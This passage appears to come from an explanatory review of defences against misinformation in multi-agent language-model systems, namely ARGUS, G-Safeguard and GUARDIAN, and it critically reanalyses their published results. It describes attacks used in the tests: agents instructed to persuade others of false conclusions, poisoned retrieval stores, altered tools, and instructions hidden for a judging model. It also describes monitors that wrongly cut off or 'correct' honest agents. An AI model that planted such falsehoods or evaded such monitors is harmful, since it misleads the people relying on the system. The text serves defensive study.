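
When the same model filled all five positions in the chain, 62.7 percent of the final versions kept the original meaning, and an average of 31 percent of the statements in a version had no support in the original. With five different models, only 31.3 percent kept the meaning, and 59 percent of statements were unsupported. Cao and Dou then sent each claim with a record of its source, evidence, history and whether it was unsupported. With the same model in every position, 97 percent of the final versions kept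 their meaning, and only 2.1 percent of statements were unsupported.

Some of this improvement may come from the format, since an agent that fills in a form with a field for the claim may just copy it. The experiment also measured how much the claims changed, not whether they were true, and the agents would have passed on a false claim just as accurately. But a writer who receives "twelve spaces, unconfirmed" instead of just "twelve spaces" has a reason to ask the depot.

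Searching helps with outdated knowledge. For example, FacTool correctly rejected the claim that Argentina had not won the World Cup since 1986. But a search fails if nobody has published the new fact yet, or if old pages outnumber the new one. Benchmarks can hide this problem. Trinh and colleagues blocked search results from after each dataset's cut-off date. This was a fair way to keep their system from finding the answers, but it means their scores don't show how the system handles news.

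If a tool splits a text badly, the check can fail before the search begins. If the tool shortens the bus claim to "these buses lose 45 percent of their range", it drops the freezing weather and checks something the researcher never said. Splitting can also lose the links between claims. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a sumo wrestler who "committed match-fixing, ending his career in 2011". Their system splits this into separate claims that he fixed matches and that his career ended in 2011. Both could be true even if he had retired because of an injury.

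Contaminated evidence is harder to notice, because every step of the check can work as intended. A tool that counts agreeing sources would assign higher confidence with each copy of the 45 percent figure, including the one in the council's own earlier report. Credibility ratings help against content farms, but they apply to publishers, and a respected publisher can repeat a wrong number. Attackers can also target the checker, for example by wording a claim to misdirect the search or by hiding instructions for the model that judges it, as Wei and colleagues describe in their survey.

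### When the checker makes the same mistake

A calculation shows how much shared sources matter. Suppose agents get 10 percent of their claims wrong and a checker misses 20 percent of those errors, which is about the share of false claims that FacTool and ED2D each missed in the tests above. If the checker's mistakes are independent of the agents', 2 percent of all claims are errors that pass the check.

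If half of the agents' errors come from a source the checker also trusts, such as the web page about the buses, the checker accepts all of those errors, which make up 5 percent of all claims. It also misses 20 percent of the remaining errors, or another 1 percent of all claims. In total, 6 percent of all claims are errors that pass, three times as many as before.

More generally, if $e$ is the share of claims that are wrong, $m$ is the share of independent errors the checker misses, and $s$ is the share of errors that come from a shared source, the share of claims that are wrong and still pass is

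$$e\,[\,s+(1-s)\,m\,].$$

Even a checker that caught every independent error would let 5 percent through in this example. Adding a second checker that relied on the same source would only reduce the 6 percent to 5.2 percent. If the second checker used different sources and missed 20 percent of the errors that reached it, 1.2 percent would get through. The choice of sources therefore matters more here than the number of checkers.

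The assumption that half of the errors are shared is only illustrative, and the true share will vary between systems. But some errors are likely to be shared when checkers run on similar models and search the same web as the agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that verifiers often have the same information as the agents they check, and recommends that verifiers state what they checked and where. If the council's checker reported that its only evidence was the page the researcher had used, the writer could give the second opinion very little weight.

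Without that information, the checker's approval can reinforce the kind of false consensus that *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes. Its approval is probably more persuasive than another agent's because checking is its job.

### How people reacted to right and wrong explanations

Han and colleagues measured how well a mistaken checker can persuade people. They recruited 200 native English speakers and asked each to judge ten true and ten false claims from Snopes25. Depending on their group, participants saw no explanation, ED2D's verdict with the full debate, the Snopes article, or both. The researchers offered a bonus for correct answers and warned participants that AI might have written some of the explanations and that these could be unreliable.

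Half of the participants saw claims that ED2D had judged correctly, and the other half saw claims it had misjudged. The table shows how often participants judged the false claims correctly.

| Explanation shown | ED2D was right | ED2D was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 59.6% |
| ED2D | 80.4% | 42.0% |
| Snopes | 85.6% | 81.2% |
| Both | 88.0% | 68.0% |

When ED2D was right, its explanations helped readers almost as much as those by professional fact-checkers, but when it was wrong, readers did worse than with no help. Its mistakes also made professional fact-checks less effective. Readers' accuracy fell from 81.2 percent with the Snopes article alone to 68.0 percent when a mistaken ED2D explanation appeared beside it. Accuracy on true claims also fell, from 68.8 to 52.0 percent, when ED2D called them false.

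The correct explanations also helped participants later, when they judged ten new claims on their own. Those who had read the explanations got 75.9 percent right, compared with 66.9 percent for those who had seen none. Each group had only 25 people, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

Han and colleagues tested only people, and agents may react differently. An agent could be easier to mislead than a person, because the models in the 2024 chat room experiment readily accepted false answers that came with invented evidence. But an agent could also check the cited sources itself, which few human readers do.

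## ARGUS, a corrective agent placed on message channels

A language model can sometimes use its own knowledge to reject a false statement, without the outside evidence that fact-checking tools look for. Li and colleagues designed ARGUS (Adaptive Reasoning and Goal-aware Unified Shield) to use that knowledge. It places a corrective agent on selected channels, where the agent checks passing messages for false statements and rewrites them for the receiver. ARGUS needs no training, so a developer could add it to an existing system.

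Li and colleagues posted a preprint in May 2025, and ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, accepted a later version for 2026. The main results are the same in both. The ICLR version adds two topologies, a test of the scoring weights, and task success rates for versions of ARGUS with parts removed.

### How ARGUS ranks the channels

Before the first round of work, the agents have sent no messages, so ARGUS has to rank the channels by topology alone. It uses edge betweenness, which measures how often a channel lies on the shortest route between two agents. For a channel $e$, the score is

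$$T(e)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\sigma_{ij}(e)}{\sigma_{ij}}.$$

Here $\sigma_{ij}$ is the number of shortest routes from agent $i$ to agent $j$, $\sigma_{ij}(e)$ is the number of those routes that use channel $e$, and $N$ is a scaling constant. If a pair of agents has two shortest routes, a channel on only one of them gets half a point for that pair.

The table shows each channel's points, before dividing by $N$, in the town council's current system and in the same system with an added channel that carries an outline directly from the planner to the writer.

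| Channel | Without the direct channel | With the direct channel |
|---|---|---|
| Planner to researcher | 3 | 1 |
| Planner to writer | none | 2 |
| Researcher to writer | 4 | 2 |
| Writer to reviewer | 3 | 3 |
| Reviewer to writer | 1 | 1 |

Without the direct channel, the researcher's channel to the writer has the highest score because it lies on all four routes from the planner and the researcher to the writer and the reviewer. Adding the direct channel halves that score because the planner no longer needs to go through the researcher. But the writer still gets its figures from the researcher, so the false 45 percent is just as likely to arrive through that channel. Edge betweenness is a reasonable first guess when there are no messages to read, but it doesn't measure what each channel carries.

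ARGUS first picks each agent's highest-scoring outgoing channel, which spreads its monitoring across the senders, and then fills any remaining places from the other channels. If it could monitor only four of the five channels in the second system, it would leave out the one from the planner to the researcher.

After the first round, ARGUS can also use the messages. Suppose an attacker wants the council to reject electric buses and plants several false claims about range, battery life and fires. The corrective agent writes a description of the attacker's likely goal, such as "persuade the council that electric buses fail in cold towns". ARGUS then converts this description and each sentence in the messages into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 when the texts are close in meaning.

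If the corrective agent has recorded $p$ different suspected goals, with embeddings $v_1,\dots,v_p$, a sentence $s$ with embedding $\Phi(s)$ gets the average similarity

$$S(s)=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\cos(\Phi(s),v_i).$$

Each channel takes the score of its most similar sentence, or zero if no sentence reaches a set threshold. ARGUS combines this similarity score $R(e)$ with the topology score $T(e)$ and a frequency score $F(e)$ for the number of messages on the channel:

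$$\text{Score}(e)=0.2\,T(e)+0.2\,F(e)+0.6\,R(e).$$

In the second version of the council's system, topology is scaled by the twelve ordered pairs of agents, so the researcher's channel to the writer has a topology score of 2/12, or about 0.17. If it is also the busiest channel, with a frequency score of 1, and has a similarity of 0.8, its total is about 0.71. The writer's channel to the reviewer has a higher topology score of 0.25, but its frequency score and similarity are both 0.5, so its total is 0.45 and the suspicious messages have moved the researcher's channel to the top of the ranking.

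This example scales frequency so that the busiest channel gets 1, but the published formula uses a plain count of messages. Unless the software rescales that count, four messages add 0.8 to a channel's score, which is the most that the topology and similarity parts can add combined. The ranking would then mostly follow message volume.

Averaging over the suspected goals can also weaken the effect of a correct guess. A sentence that scores 0.8 for similarity to the attacker's real goal and 0.2 for each of two mistaken guesses would average only 0.4, which might fall below the threshold. A true sentence about winter range may also closely resemble a false goal on the same subject. Flagging it would waste some attention, but the corrective agent still has to judge the message itself.

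### How the corrective agent rewrites a message

Suppose the researcher now writes: "These buses lose 45 percent of their range in freezing weather, so the council will need twelve spares. Charging takes five hours." If ARGUS is placed on the channel, it goes through the message sentence by sentence. Li and colleagues instruct it to look for factual claims, contradictions, vague wording and anything that conflicts with common sense.

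ARGUS then compares each suspicious part with the information its own model learned in training. The training data may have covered electric buses well enough for ARGUS to identify 45 percent as too high, even if it included no test results for this bus. If ARGUS finds no important conflict, it has no reason to change the message.

When ARGUS finds a conflict, it writes a correction meant to persuade the receiver. It explains what went wrong, keeps the useful parts of the message and fits the correction into the conversation. Here it might leave the charging time unchanged, say that a 45 percent loss is unusually high, suggest about 25 percent and tell the writer to recalculate the spare buses.

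The corrective agent also records the suspected goal for use in the next round, but only if the false statements look organised or clearly misleading. The council's researcher made an honest mistake by relying on one bad page, so there might be no goal to record. ARGUS would then have to rank the channels by topology and frequency. Its main method of choosing channels therefore works better against a persistent attacker than against a misled agent.

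### The test tasks and the toxicity score

To test ARGUS, Li and colleagues created MisinfoTask, a set of 108 tasks that require several agents to plan and work together. According to the blogger chipkkang9 (2026), in *[PaRev] Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems*, 29 tasks involve applying a procedure, 28 conceptual reasoning, 20 checking facts, 17 interpreting formal language and 14 logical analysis. Each task includes a false conclusion for the attacker to promote, four to eight plausible but wrong arguments for it, the true facts and a reference solution.

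Between three and six agents work on each task. A planning agent divides up the work, and the agents then reason, use tools and message one another for five rounds. In the standard setup, they choose whom to write to. After the last round, a conclusion agent reads the logs of everything the agents said and did, and writes the final answer.

Li and colleagues introduced the falsehoods by altering an agent's instructions, poisoning the shared retrieval store or altering a tool. The altered instructions made one randomly chosen agent try to persuade its neighbours of the false conclusion. A language model imitated the tools' output, so altering a tool meant adding the false arguments to that model's instructions.

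GPT-4o then scored each final answer from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supported the false conclusion. The average score is called misinformation toxicity, though it doesn't measure abusive language.

With no attack, toxicity was 1.28, so the judge found slight agreement with the false conclusions even when nobody had planted them. An attack without a defence raised toxicity to about 4.71 and reduced task success from 87.47 to 67.70 percent. Toxicity also increased from round to round as the agents repeated and built on the false claims, whereas with ARGUS it decreased.

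An average of 4.71 could mean that every answer leaned moderately towards the false conclusion, or that about half endorsed it completely while the rest rejected it. It does not mean that 47 percent of the answers were false. The town council might still make a sensible purchase after reading a slightly pessimistic report, but a report based on the false range would recommend twelve unnecessary buses.

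### Results by model and route

The table shows the results without a defence, followed by those with ARGUS. In each pair, lower toxicity and higher success are better.

| Model and measure | Altered instructions | Poisoned retrieval store | Altered tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, toxicity | 4.94 → 3.73 | 4.95 → 3.91 | 5.78 → 2.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini, task success | 67.74% → 75.86% | 65.79% → 69.77% | 68.75% → 89.66% |
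| GPT-4o, toxicity | 5.40 → 3.58 | 5.26 → 3.91 | 4.05 → 3.05 |
| GPT-4o, task success | 56.25% → 73.75% | 68.72% → 74.58% | 76.25% → 82.56% |
| DeepSeek-V3, toxicity | 4.96 → 3.11 | 4.85 → 3.77 | 3.96 → 2.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3, task success | 83.75% → 86.44% | 72.15% → 76.79% | 86.25% → 89.75% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, toxicity | 4.20 → 3.60 | 4.68 → 4.13 | 3.49 → 2.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, task success | 62.50% → 65.78% | 71.43% → 77.02% | 70.01% → 74.43% |

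ARGUS improved both measures in all twelve combinations. That consistency is better evidence than any single result, since many of the gains are small. With DeepSeek-V3 and altered instructions, for example, success rose by 2.69 percentage points, or about three of 108 tasks.

The benefit varied a lot. GPT-4o-mini gained 20.91 points against the altered tool, and GPT-4o gained 17.50 against altered instructions. Those two results account for 44 percent of the total gain in success across the table. The other ten combinations gained 4.8 points on average.

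Models with similar toxicity can also differ in task success. Under altered instructions and without a defence, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 had almost the same toxicity, but their success rates were 68 and 84 percent respectively. An answer can match the reference solution closely enough to pass while still supporting part of the attacker's false conclusion. The council could therefore receive a complete, well-structured report that counts as a success but gives the wrong winter range.

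ARGUS was least effective against the poisoned retrieval store, where it reduced toxicity by 20.38 percent, compared with 28.18 percent for altered instructions and 35.95 percent for the altered tool. This may be because every agent could retrieve the false arguments directly. ARGUS reads messages between agents, so it sees a false document only after an agent has used it.

Li and colleagues also tried Self-Check, which tells the agents to re-examine the information they process. Averaged over the table, Self-Check raised task success by 1.4 points and reduced toxicity only from 4.71 to 4.41, while ARGUS reduced it to 3.40. This supports using a separate agent to check messages, although some of the difference may come from the extra computation ARGUS uses on each message. G-Safeguard, which cuts the channels of agents that a trained detector flags as risky, reduced average toxicity to 3.95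 but left task success almost unchanged.

ARGUS also reduced toxicity when the agents worked in a chain and when every agent could write to every other. In the ICLR version, Li and colleagues added circle and star arrangements, again with positive results, so the method doesn't seem to depend on one topology.

### How large the improvement was

The abstract says toxicity fell by an average of 28.17 percent and task success improved by about 10.33 percent. The toxicity figure matches the table and is the average of the relative reductions for the three routes.

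The second figure in the abstract, 10.33 percent, is harder to reproduce. In the table, the average success rate under attack is 70.80 percent without a defence and 78.03 percent with ARGUS. That is a gain of 7.2 percentage points, or 10.2 percent in relative terms, which is close to the abstract's figure but not equal to it. The difference is exactly 10.33 points if the starting rate is instead 67.70 percent, which Li and colleagues give as the success rate for systems under attack. The abstract's figure is therefore probably in percentage points, with a starting rate about three points below the table's average. The 7.2-point gain is safer to use because both of its rates come from the same table.

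The attacks raised toxicity by 3.43 points over a system with no attack, and ARGUS removed 1.31 of those points, or about 38 percent, leaving most of the added toxicity in place. This may be the source of the 38.24 percent figure in the preprint's introduction, which conflicts with the 28.17 percent in its abstract.

Some of the success rates can't come from a single run of all 108 tasks. For example, 83.75 percent is exactly 67 out of 80, but no whole number out of 108 gives that percentage. Six of the twelve rates without a defence correspond to whole numbers out of 80. Some tasks may have failed to run or dropped out for another reason. If different tasks dropped out with and without ARGUS, part of the gain could come from the change in tasks.

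The scoring adds further uncertainty because GPT-4o, one of the four models tested, judged both toxicity and task success. A persuasive correction might raise GPT-4o's scores as well as influence the other agents. Human scores for a sample of the answers would help rule this out. All four models are at least a year and a half old, so current models may resist the planted claims better or respond differently to corrections.

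### Removing parts of ARGUS

Li and colleagues removed parts of ARGUS one at a time to see how much each contributed. The toxicity scores in the table come from the preprint. The last column averages the success rates that the ICLR version gives for the three routes.

| Version | Toxicity, altered instructions | Toxicity, poisoned store | Toxicity, altered tool | Average task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
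| No defence | 4.876 | 4.934 | 4.244 | 67.9% |
| Complete ARGUS | 3.502 | 3.929 | 2.767 | 77.8% |
| Does not re-rank the channels | 4.548 | 4.562 | 3.798 | 69.1% |
| Does not reason step by step | 3.897 | 4.154 | 2.976 | 74.1% |
| Does not correct over several rounds | 4.631 | 4.614 | 3.879 | 67.9% |
| Complete ARGUS with the true facts | 3.317 | 3.772 | 2.538 | 81.5% |

The toxicity and success figures may come from different runs, since the toxicity scores mostly match averages over all four models, while the success rates are closest to those of GPT-4o-mini alone. The ranking of the versions is still informative.

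ARGUS depended most on correcting over several rounds. Without this, task success was no better than with no defence. A single correction may have little effect when a compromised agent keeps repeating its claim, or when the other agents keep finding the same false document. The detailed reasoning steps mattered less. ARGUS kept 71 to 86 percent of its reduction in toxicity without them, so a simpler instruction to the corrective agent might work nearly as well.

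Without re-ranking, ARGUS lost between 63 and 76 percent of its reduction in toxicity. This large effect is puzzling because ARGUS watched every channel except one in the preprint's experiments, so re-ranking could change only which channel went unwatched. That choice could be important in a chain of three agents with two channels, but in a mesh of six agents, ARGUS would watch 29 of the 30 one-way channels whatever the ranking.

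A test of the weights in the ICLR version has the same problem. When Li and colleagues removed one weight, which chipkkang9 identifies as the one for similarity to the suspected goal, toxicity under altered instructions rose from 3.73 to 4.59. The score with no defence was 4.94, so removing a weight that only helps to choose the unwatched channel cancelled about 70 percent of the defence's benefit.

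Removing the re-ranking may also have changed something else, such as whether the corrective agent could use the goal it had recorded in the previous round. Knowing what an attacker wants could make the next false message easier to recognise. But a better guess at the goal did not always go with a larger benefit. The corrective agent identified the goal most accurately under altered instructions, as chipkkang9 points out, while toxicity fell most with the altered tool.

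The usual reason to rank channels is to save work by watching only a few. These experiments don't show that ARGUS can do this. A more useful test would compare the same corrective agent on a quarter, half and all of the channels, and include a version that chooses its channels at random.

### When the corrective agent had the true facts

The corrective agent could fail because it doesn't know the truth or because it can't get the truth into the final answer. Li and colleagues gave it the true facts for each task to separate these possibilities.

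The true facts helped only slightly. Toxicity fell from 3.502 to 3.317 under altered instructions, and by similar amounts for the other two routes. ARGUS had left toxicity an average of 2.12 points above the no-attack level across the three routes, and the true facts removed 0.19 of those points, or about 9 percent.

Most of the remaining harm therefore has another cause. The other agents may have received the corrections but not accepted them, especially while a compromised agent kept arguing. Some false claims could also have passed through the one unwatched channel.

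The conclusion agent is another likely cause. It reads the logs of what every agent said and did, so it may find false claims in the compromised agent's records even if ARGUS has corrected every message that agent sent. In the council's system, the writer might receive the corrected figure of 25 percent while the researcher's notes still say 45 percent. An agent that summarises both would have to decide which figure to trust. Cleaning the logs, or checking the final answer as well, might therefore help more than a better-informed corrective agent, but Li and colleagues did not test either change.

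Outside evidence may have added little here because Li and colleagues built the test around falsehoods that contradict the models' existing knowledge, so the corrective agent often had the true facts already. The same experiment could show a much larger gain on questions that the model can't answer from memory.

### What happens with correct messages and unfamiliar facts

The preprint reports no runs of ARGUS on tasks without an attack. The toxicity rate of 1.28 and the success rate of 87.47 percent come from systems without ARGUS, so they don't measure its effect on ordinary work. Li and colleagues also don't give a false alarm rate.

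ARGUS could make ordinary work worse. Its corrective agent looks for vague wording and departures from common sense, but honest messages often contain these too. The agent might replace a correct but surprising charging time with a more typical one, which could mislead the writer as easily as ED2D's mistaken explanations misled the people who read them.

ARGUS may also catch mistakes unrelated to the attack, because it adds an agent that rereads messages. When given the true facts, ARGUS reached 91.67 percent success against the altered tool, compared with 87.47 percent for systems under no attack. The two rates may come from different models, so the comparison is only suggestive. Running ARGUS without an attack would show how much of its benefit comes from catching ordinary mistakes rather than stopping misinformation.

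Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their study mainly covers falsehoods about things the models already know. They expect information that changes over time or comes from outside sources to need a combination of defences. chipkkang9 gives current regulations, market data and a company's internal documents as examples of such information, and adds that a corrective agent with outdated or wrong knowledge may confidently introduce an error.

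If a manufacturer had just released a battery that lost only 10 percent of its range in the cold, the researcher might report this correctly, but a corrective agent relying on older knowledge might change the figure back to 25 percent.

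## GUARDIAN and G-Safeguard, which cut off suspect agents

G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN represent the conversation as a graph, detect agents whose messages stand out from the rest, and cut those agents off. This is a form of anomaly detection, which banks use to find fraud. The tools don't check facts, so they can't wrongly "correct" a true figure, and they don't need information about how far an electric bus can travel in winter. But they rely on the assumption that the agent behaving unusually is the one that is wrong.

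### How G-Safeguard learns to recognise attackers

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, trained a detector on conversations in which they had labelled the attackers. They had groups of GPT-4o-mini agents answer quiz questions and told some of the agents to spread misinformation. The groups ranged from sparsely connected networks to ones in which every agent could write to every other.

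After each round of a new conversation, G-Safeguard converts each agent's messages so far into an embedding, and does the same for the messages on each channel. A graph neural network, a model designed for data about connected points, then combines each agent's embedding with those of the agents that write to it, and uses the result to estimate the probability that the agent is under attack. If G-Safeguard rates an agent as high risk, it removes all of that agent's outgoing channels for the next round, so the agent can still read messages but can't send any.

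Wang and colleagues measured the share of agents that gave malicious or incorrect answers. The table shows some of their results for a star topology.

| Model and attack | First answers | After three rounds, no defence | After three rounds, with G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, false claims about common-sense questions | 24.68% | 74.37% | 29.06% |
| DeepSeek-V3, false messages in an agent's memory | 8.78% | 42.96% | 12.28% |
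| GPT-4o-mini, attack through a tool | 2.67% | 40.18% | 3.57% |
| GPT-4o, false claims about maths problems | 10.59% | 7.20% | 7.20% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, attack through a tool | 6.67% | 16.67% | 25.00% |

In the first three rows, G-Safeguard kept the share close to where it started, so it stopped most of the spread. The first answers include ordinary mistakes, which cutting channels can't fix. In the maths test, the discussion reduced the number of wrong answers despite the attack, and the defence had nothing to improve.

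With Claude 3.5 Haiku, G-Safeguard made the tool attack more effective in all four topologies tested, by 3 to 8 percentage points. The detector was trained on GPT-4o-mini's conversations, so it may have cut off agents that were resisting the attack, but the results don't show whether this happened.

The detector also worked in larger groups. After training on groups of eight agents, it reduced the share of bad answers in a group of 65 from 50.77 to 11.54 percent.

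These agents all worked on the same question, so losing one did the group little harm. It would do more harm in the town council's system, where each agent has a different job.

Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that G-Safeguard can't prevent the first infections, because it has to analyze some messages before it can identify an attacker. By then, other agents may already be repeating the false claim. Rating agents only by risk doesn't separate these misled agents from the attacker. Two later defences, INFA-Guard and PropGuard, try to tell them apart.

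### One round of GUARDIAN

Labelled attacks are easy to produce in an experiment but scarce in real systems, so *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) uses a detector that learns from the conversation itself, without labels.

Suppose the council gives the question about winter range to four identical research agents, A, B, C and D, which can all read one another's replies. A, B and C report a loss of 25 percent. D reports 45 percent and argues at length for twelve spare buses.

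GUARDIAN first uses BERT, an older language model, to turn each reply into an embedding vector. It then builds a graph in which each agent appears once per round. An arrow runs from an agent's reply in one round to each agent that reads it in the next.

The next step compresses this graph. One network mixes each agent's vector with those of nearby agents, and another combines the rounds so far. The result is a shorter vector for each agent. To decide what to keep, GUARDIAN minimises

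$$I(X;Z)-\beta\,I(Z;Y),$$

where $X$ is the original replies, $Z$ the compressed version and $Y$ the outcome of the discussion. $I$ measures how much one of these reveals about another. The first term rewards GUARDIAN for discarding detail, and the second rewards it for keeping whatever helps to predict the outcome. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance.

GUARDIAN then tries to rebuild the original graph from the compressed version. Patterns that several agents share are easier to rebuild than something only one agent wrote. Two losses measure the errors. For $n$ agents, the loss for the replies is

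$$L_{\text{att}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i-\hat{x}_i\rVert^2.$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of agent $i$'s reply and $\hat{x}_i$ is the rebuilt version. The loss is the average squared distance between the two.

The loss for the channels is

$$L_{\text{stru}}=-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\left[a_{ij}\log p_{ij}+(1-a_{ij})\log(1-p_{ij})\right].$$

In this formula, $a_{ij}$ is 1 if there is a channel from agent $i$ to agent $j$ and 0 if there isn't, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that GUARDIAN gives to that channel. The loss measures how badly GUARDIAN predicts who wrote to whom. If a channel exists, the penalty is 0.11 at a probability of 0.9 and 1.61 at a probability of 0.2 (using natural logarithms).

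During training, GUARDIAN adds the two losses with weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. It worked best with $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.5. The table applies the same weighting to each agent's own errors, using invented error values and $\alpha=0.4$.

| Agent | Reported loss of range | Reply error | Channel error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| B | 25% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
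| C | 25% | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| D | 45% | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

D has the highest score, so GUARDIAN removes it and its channels from all later rounds. The channel errors barely matter here because every agent writes to every other agent, but they could be more informative in a network with fewer channels.

If A, B and C still disagreed, they would discuss the question again. GUARDIAN would update its training on the history without D, score the remaining agents, and remove at most one more.

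Zhou and colleagues give a real example of this pattern. Four agents had to work out how many of 35 marbles were red. Two correctly answered 8, one answered 6, and a malicious agent answered 5.950513. GUARDIAN removed the malicious agent after the first round and the agent that answered 6 after the second. The remaining two agreed on 8.

The paper also claims to prove that compression limits how much information passes between agents, which would prevent errors from cascading. The proof relies on the data processing inequality, which states that compressing a reply can't increase how much it reveals about another reply. But the proof applies the inequality in the wrong direction, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The compression also happens inside the detector, so it doesn't change the messages agents send each other. GUARDIAN protects the group by removing agents, and only experiments can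 show how well that works.

### How GUARDIAN performed

Zhou and colleagues used 100 questions from each of four datasets and ran each test three times. The datasets were MMLU (general knowledge), MATH (competition problems), FEVER (checking claims against evidence) and Biographies (facts about computer scientists). Most tests used four agents. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, which are all well behind current models.

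The tests covered three problems. In the first, Zhou and colleagues planted no errors, so the only ones were the agents' own mistakes and invented facts. In the second, they told one agent to argue persuasively for a wrong answer. In the third, they altered all the messages that one agent received between the first and second rounds.

The table gives the share of correct final answers with GPT-4o. The ordinary debate had no defence. DyLAN selects the most useful agents during a discussion and ends the discussion when they agree, but it has no special defence against misinformation.

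| Problem and dataset | Ordinary debate | DyLAN | GUARDIAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' own errors, MMLU | 80.1% | 83.3% | 84.9% |
| Agents' own errors, MATH | 52.3% | 76.4% | 78.5% |
| Agents' own errors, FEVER | 33.3% | 37.4% | 41.8% |
| Compromised agent, MMLU | 70.2% | 80.1% | 81.5% |
| Compromised agent, MATH | 45.2% | 70.3% | 72.1% |
| Compromised agent, FEVER | 22.2% | 37.3% | 39.4% |
| Altered messages, MMLU | 78.2% | 81.2% | 83.7% |
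| Altered messages, MATH | 51.1% | 76.3% | 78.4% |
| Altered messages, FEVER | 23.5% | 36.5% | 38.6% |

GUARDIAN beat the ordinary debate by an average of 15.9 percentage points. DyLAN, which selects agents without looking for misinformation, beat the ordinary debate by 13.6, so most of the improvement was possible without detecting misinformation. GUARDIAN's lead over DyLAN was about two points on average, but with GPT-3.5 on MATH and no planted errors, it scored 56.2 percent, compared with 40.8 for DyLAN.

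The FEVER scores are also strangely low. The agents received the evidence and had to choose between three labels, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time. GPT-4o did no better than that in the ordinary debate, which suggests a problem with the prompts or the scoring.

Two of the other defences in the comparison used language models to check messages. Challenger told all agents that a "vicious" agent was taking part and asked them to judge incoming messages. Inspector was a separate guardian agent that rewrote messages it considered deliberately wrong. With a compromised agent and GPT-4o on MMLU, Challenger scored 45.2 percent and Inspector 38.6 percent, far below the 70.2 percent of the ordinary debate. They helped in some other tests, such as MATH with altered messages. A plausible explanation for the bad results is that a model told to expect an attacker starts to doubt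 or rewrite correct answers.

### How often GUARDIAN removed the wrong agent

In the NeurIPS version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues report what share of removals cut off a correct agent in tests with GPT-3.5 and four agents.

| Problem | MMLU | MATH | FEVER | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' own errors | 26.67% | 13.11% | 17.86% | 15.69% |
| Compromised agent | 22.22% | 8.32% | 20.53% | 13.23% |
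| Altered messages | 30.67% | 18.42% | 28.57% | 19.65% |

These percentages measure the share of removals that are mistaken, not the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct agents that are removed. If GUARDIAN removes one agent from a group with three correct members, and 30.67 percent of such removals are mistaken, each correct agent has about a 10 percent chance of removal.

How good the figures are depends on how many agents were wrong to begin with. On MATH with a compromised agent, the ordinary GPT-3.5 debate answered 32.3 percent of questions correctly. If about the same share of individual agents were right, removing an agent at random would remove a correct one roughly 32 percent of the time, much worse than GUARDIAN's 8.32 percent. On FEVER with altered messages, the same rough estimate gives 30 percent for random removal, only slightly worse than GUARDIAN's 28.57 percent.

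GUARDIAN made the most mistaken removals on every dataset when messages were altered. In that test, the problem was in the messages one agent received, and any agent that GUARDIAN removed had at worst relied on what it read. Repairing the communication channel would have been better than removing agents.

Zhou and colleagues also report an "anomaly detection rate", which averages about 80 percent. They calculate it from how often the agent GUARDIAN removed was anomalous, and give early rounds more weight. Despite its name, the rate is not the share of wrong agents that GUARDIAN caught, and neither number measures how many wrong agents stayed in the discussion.

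Using conversation history didn't always help. With GPT-3.5 on MATH, GUARDIAN's accuracy fell from 56.2 percent with four agents to 45.5 percent with seven, while the accuracy of a simpler version that used only the current round rose from 49.3 to 53.2 percent. The paper describes performance as consistent across group sizes, but on this dataset the full version was less accurate than the simpler one in groups of six and seven.

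No reported run was limited to questions that every agent answered correctly. In the runs with no planted errors, which come closest to ordinary use, between 13 and 27 percent of the agents removed were correct. Zhou and colleagues argue that removing a correct agent does little harm, because GUARDIAN removes only one agent per round and the others can usually supply the same answer.

### When the unusual agent is right

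That argument fails if the removed agent was the only one with the right answer. Suppose A, B and C all relied on the content farm and reported a 45 percent loss, while D found the manufacturer's tests and reported 25 percent. D's reply still differs from the others, and the scores could be the same as in the invented example. GUARDIAN would remove D, and the discussion would end with the other three agreeing on 45 percent.

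How often this happens depends on how hard the question is. If four agents are each right 90 percent of the time, independently, there is a 29 percent chance that exactly one is wrong and only a 0.4 percent chance that exactly one is right, so the odd one out is probably wrong. If each agent is right 35 percent of the time, about what the ordinary GPT-3.5 debate scored on MATH, there is an 11 percent chance that exactly one is wrong and a 38 percent chance that exactly one is right.

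A lone correct agent won't always stand out. In a maths problem, the wrong agents may each make a different mistake, as two did with the marbles. But agents that copied the same web page will give the same wrong answer, which makes the correct agent look more unusual. The published rates of mistaken removals don't show how often the removed agent was the only correct one.

G-Safeguard may be less likely to make this mistake, because it was trained on labelled attackers and could have learned to recognise how they argue. But it could instead have learned to flag any agent that keeps disagreeing with the majority, since the attackers in its training conversations did that too. A test with a stubborn but correct agent would show which it learned.

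Differences in role could cause a similar problem. Zhou and colleagues gave all the agents in a discussion the same role. In the council's original system, a planner and a reviewer write very different messages even when both are right, so GUARDIAN might give one of them a high score just because of its role. Wang and colleagues did test G-Safeguard on agents with different roles, and it identified attackers with more than 80 percent accuracy.

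A false message can also look too normal to be detected. The vectors for "range falls by 45 percent" and "range falls by 25 percent" may be very close. In *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Pan, Liu and colleagues criticise existing graph-based detectors for relying on coarse information about whole sentences and missing small differences in wording. D was easy to find in the example because it also argued for twelve buses.

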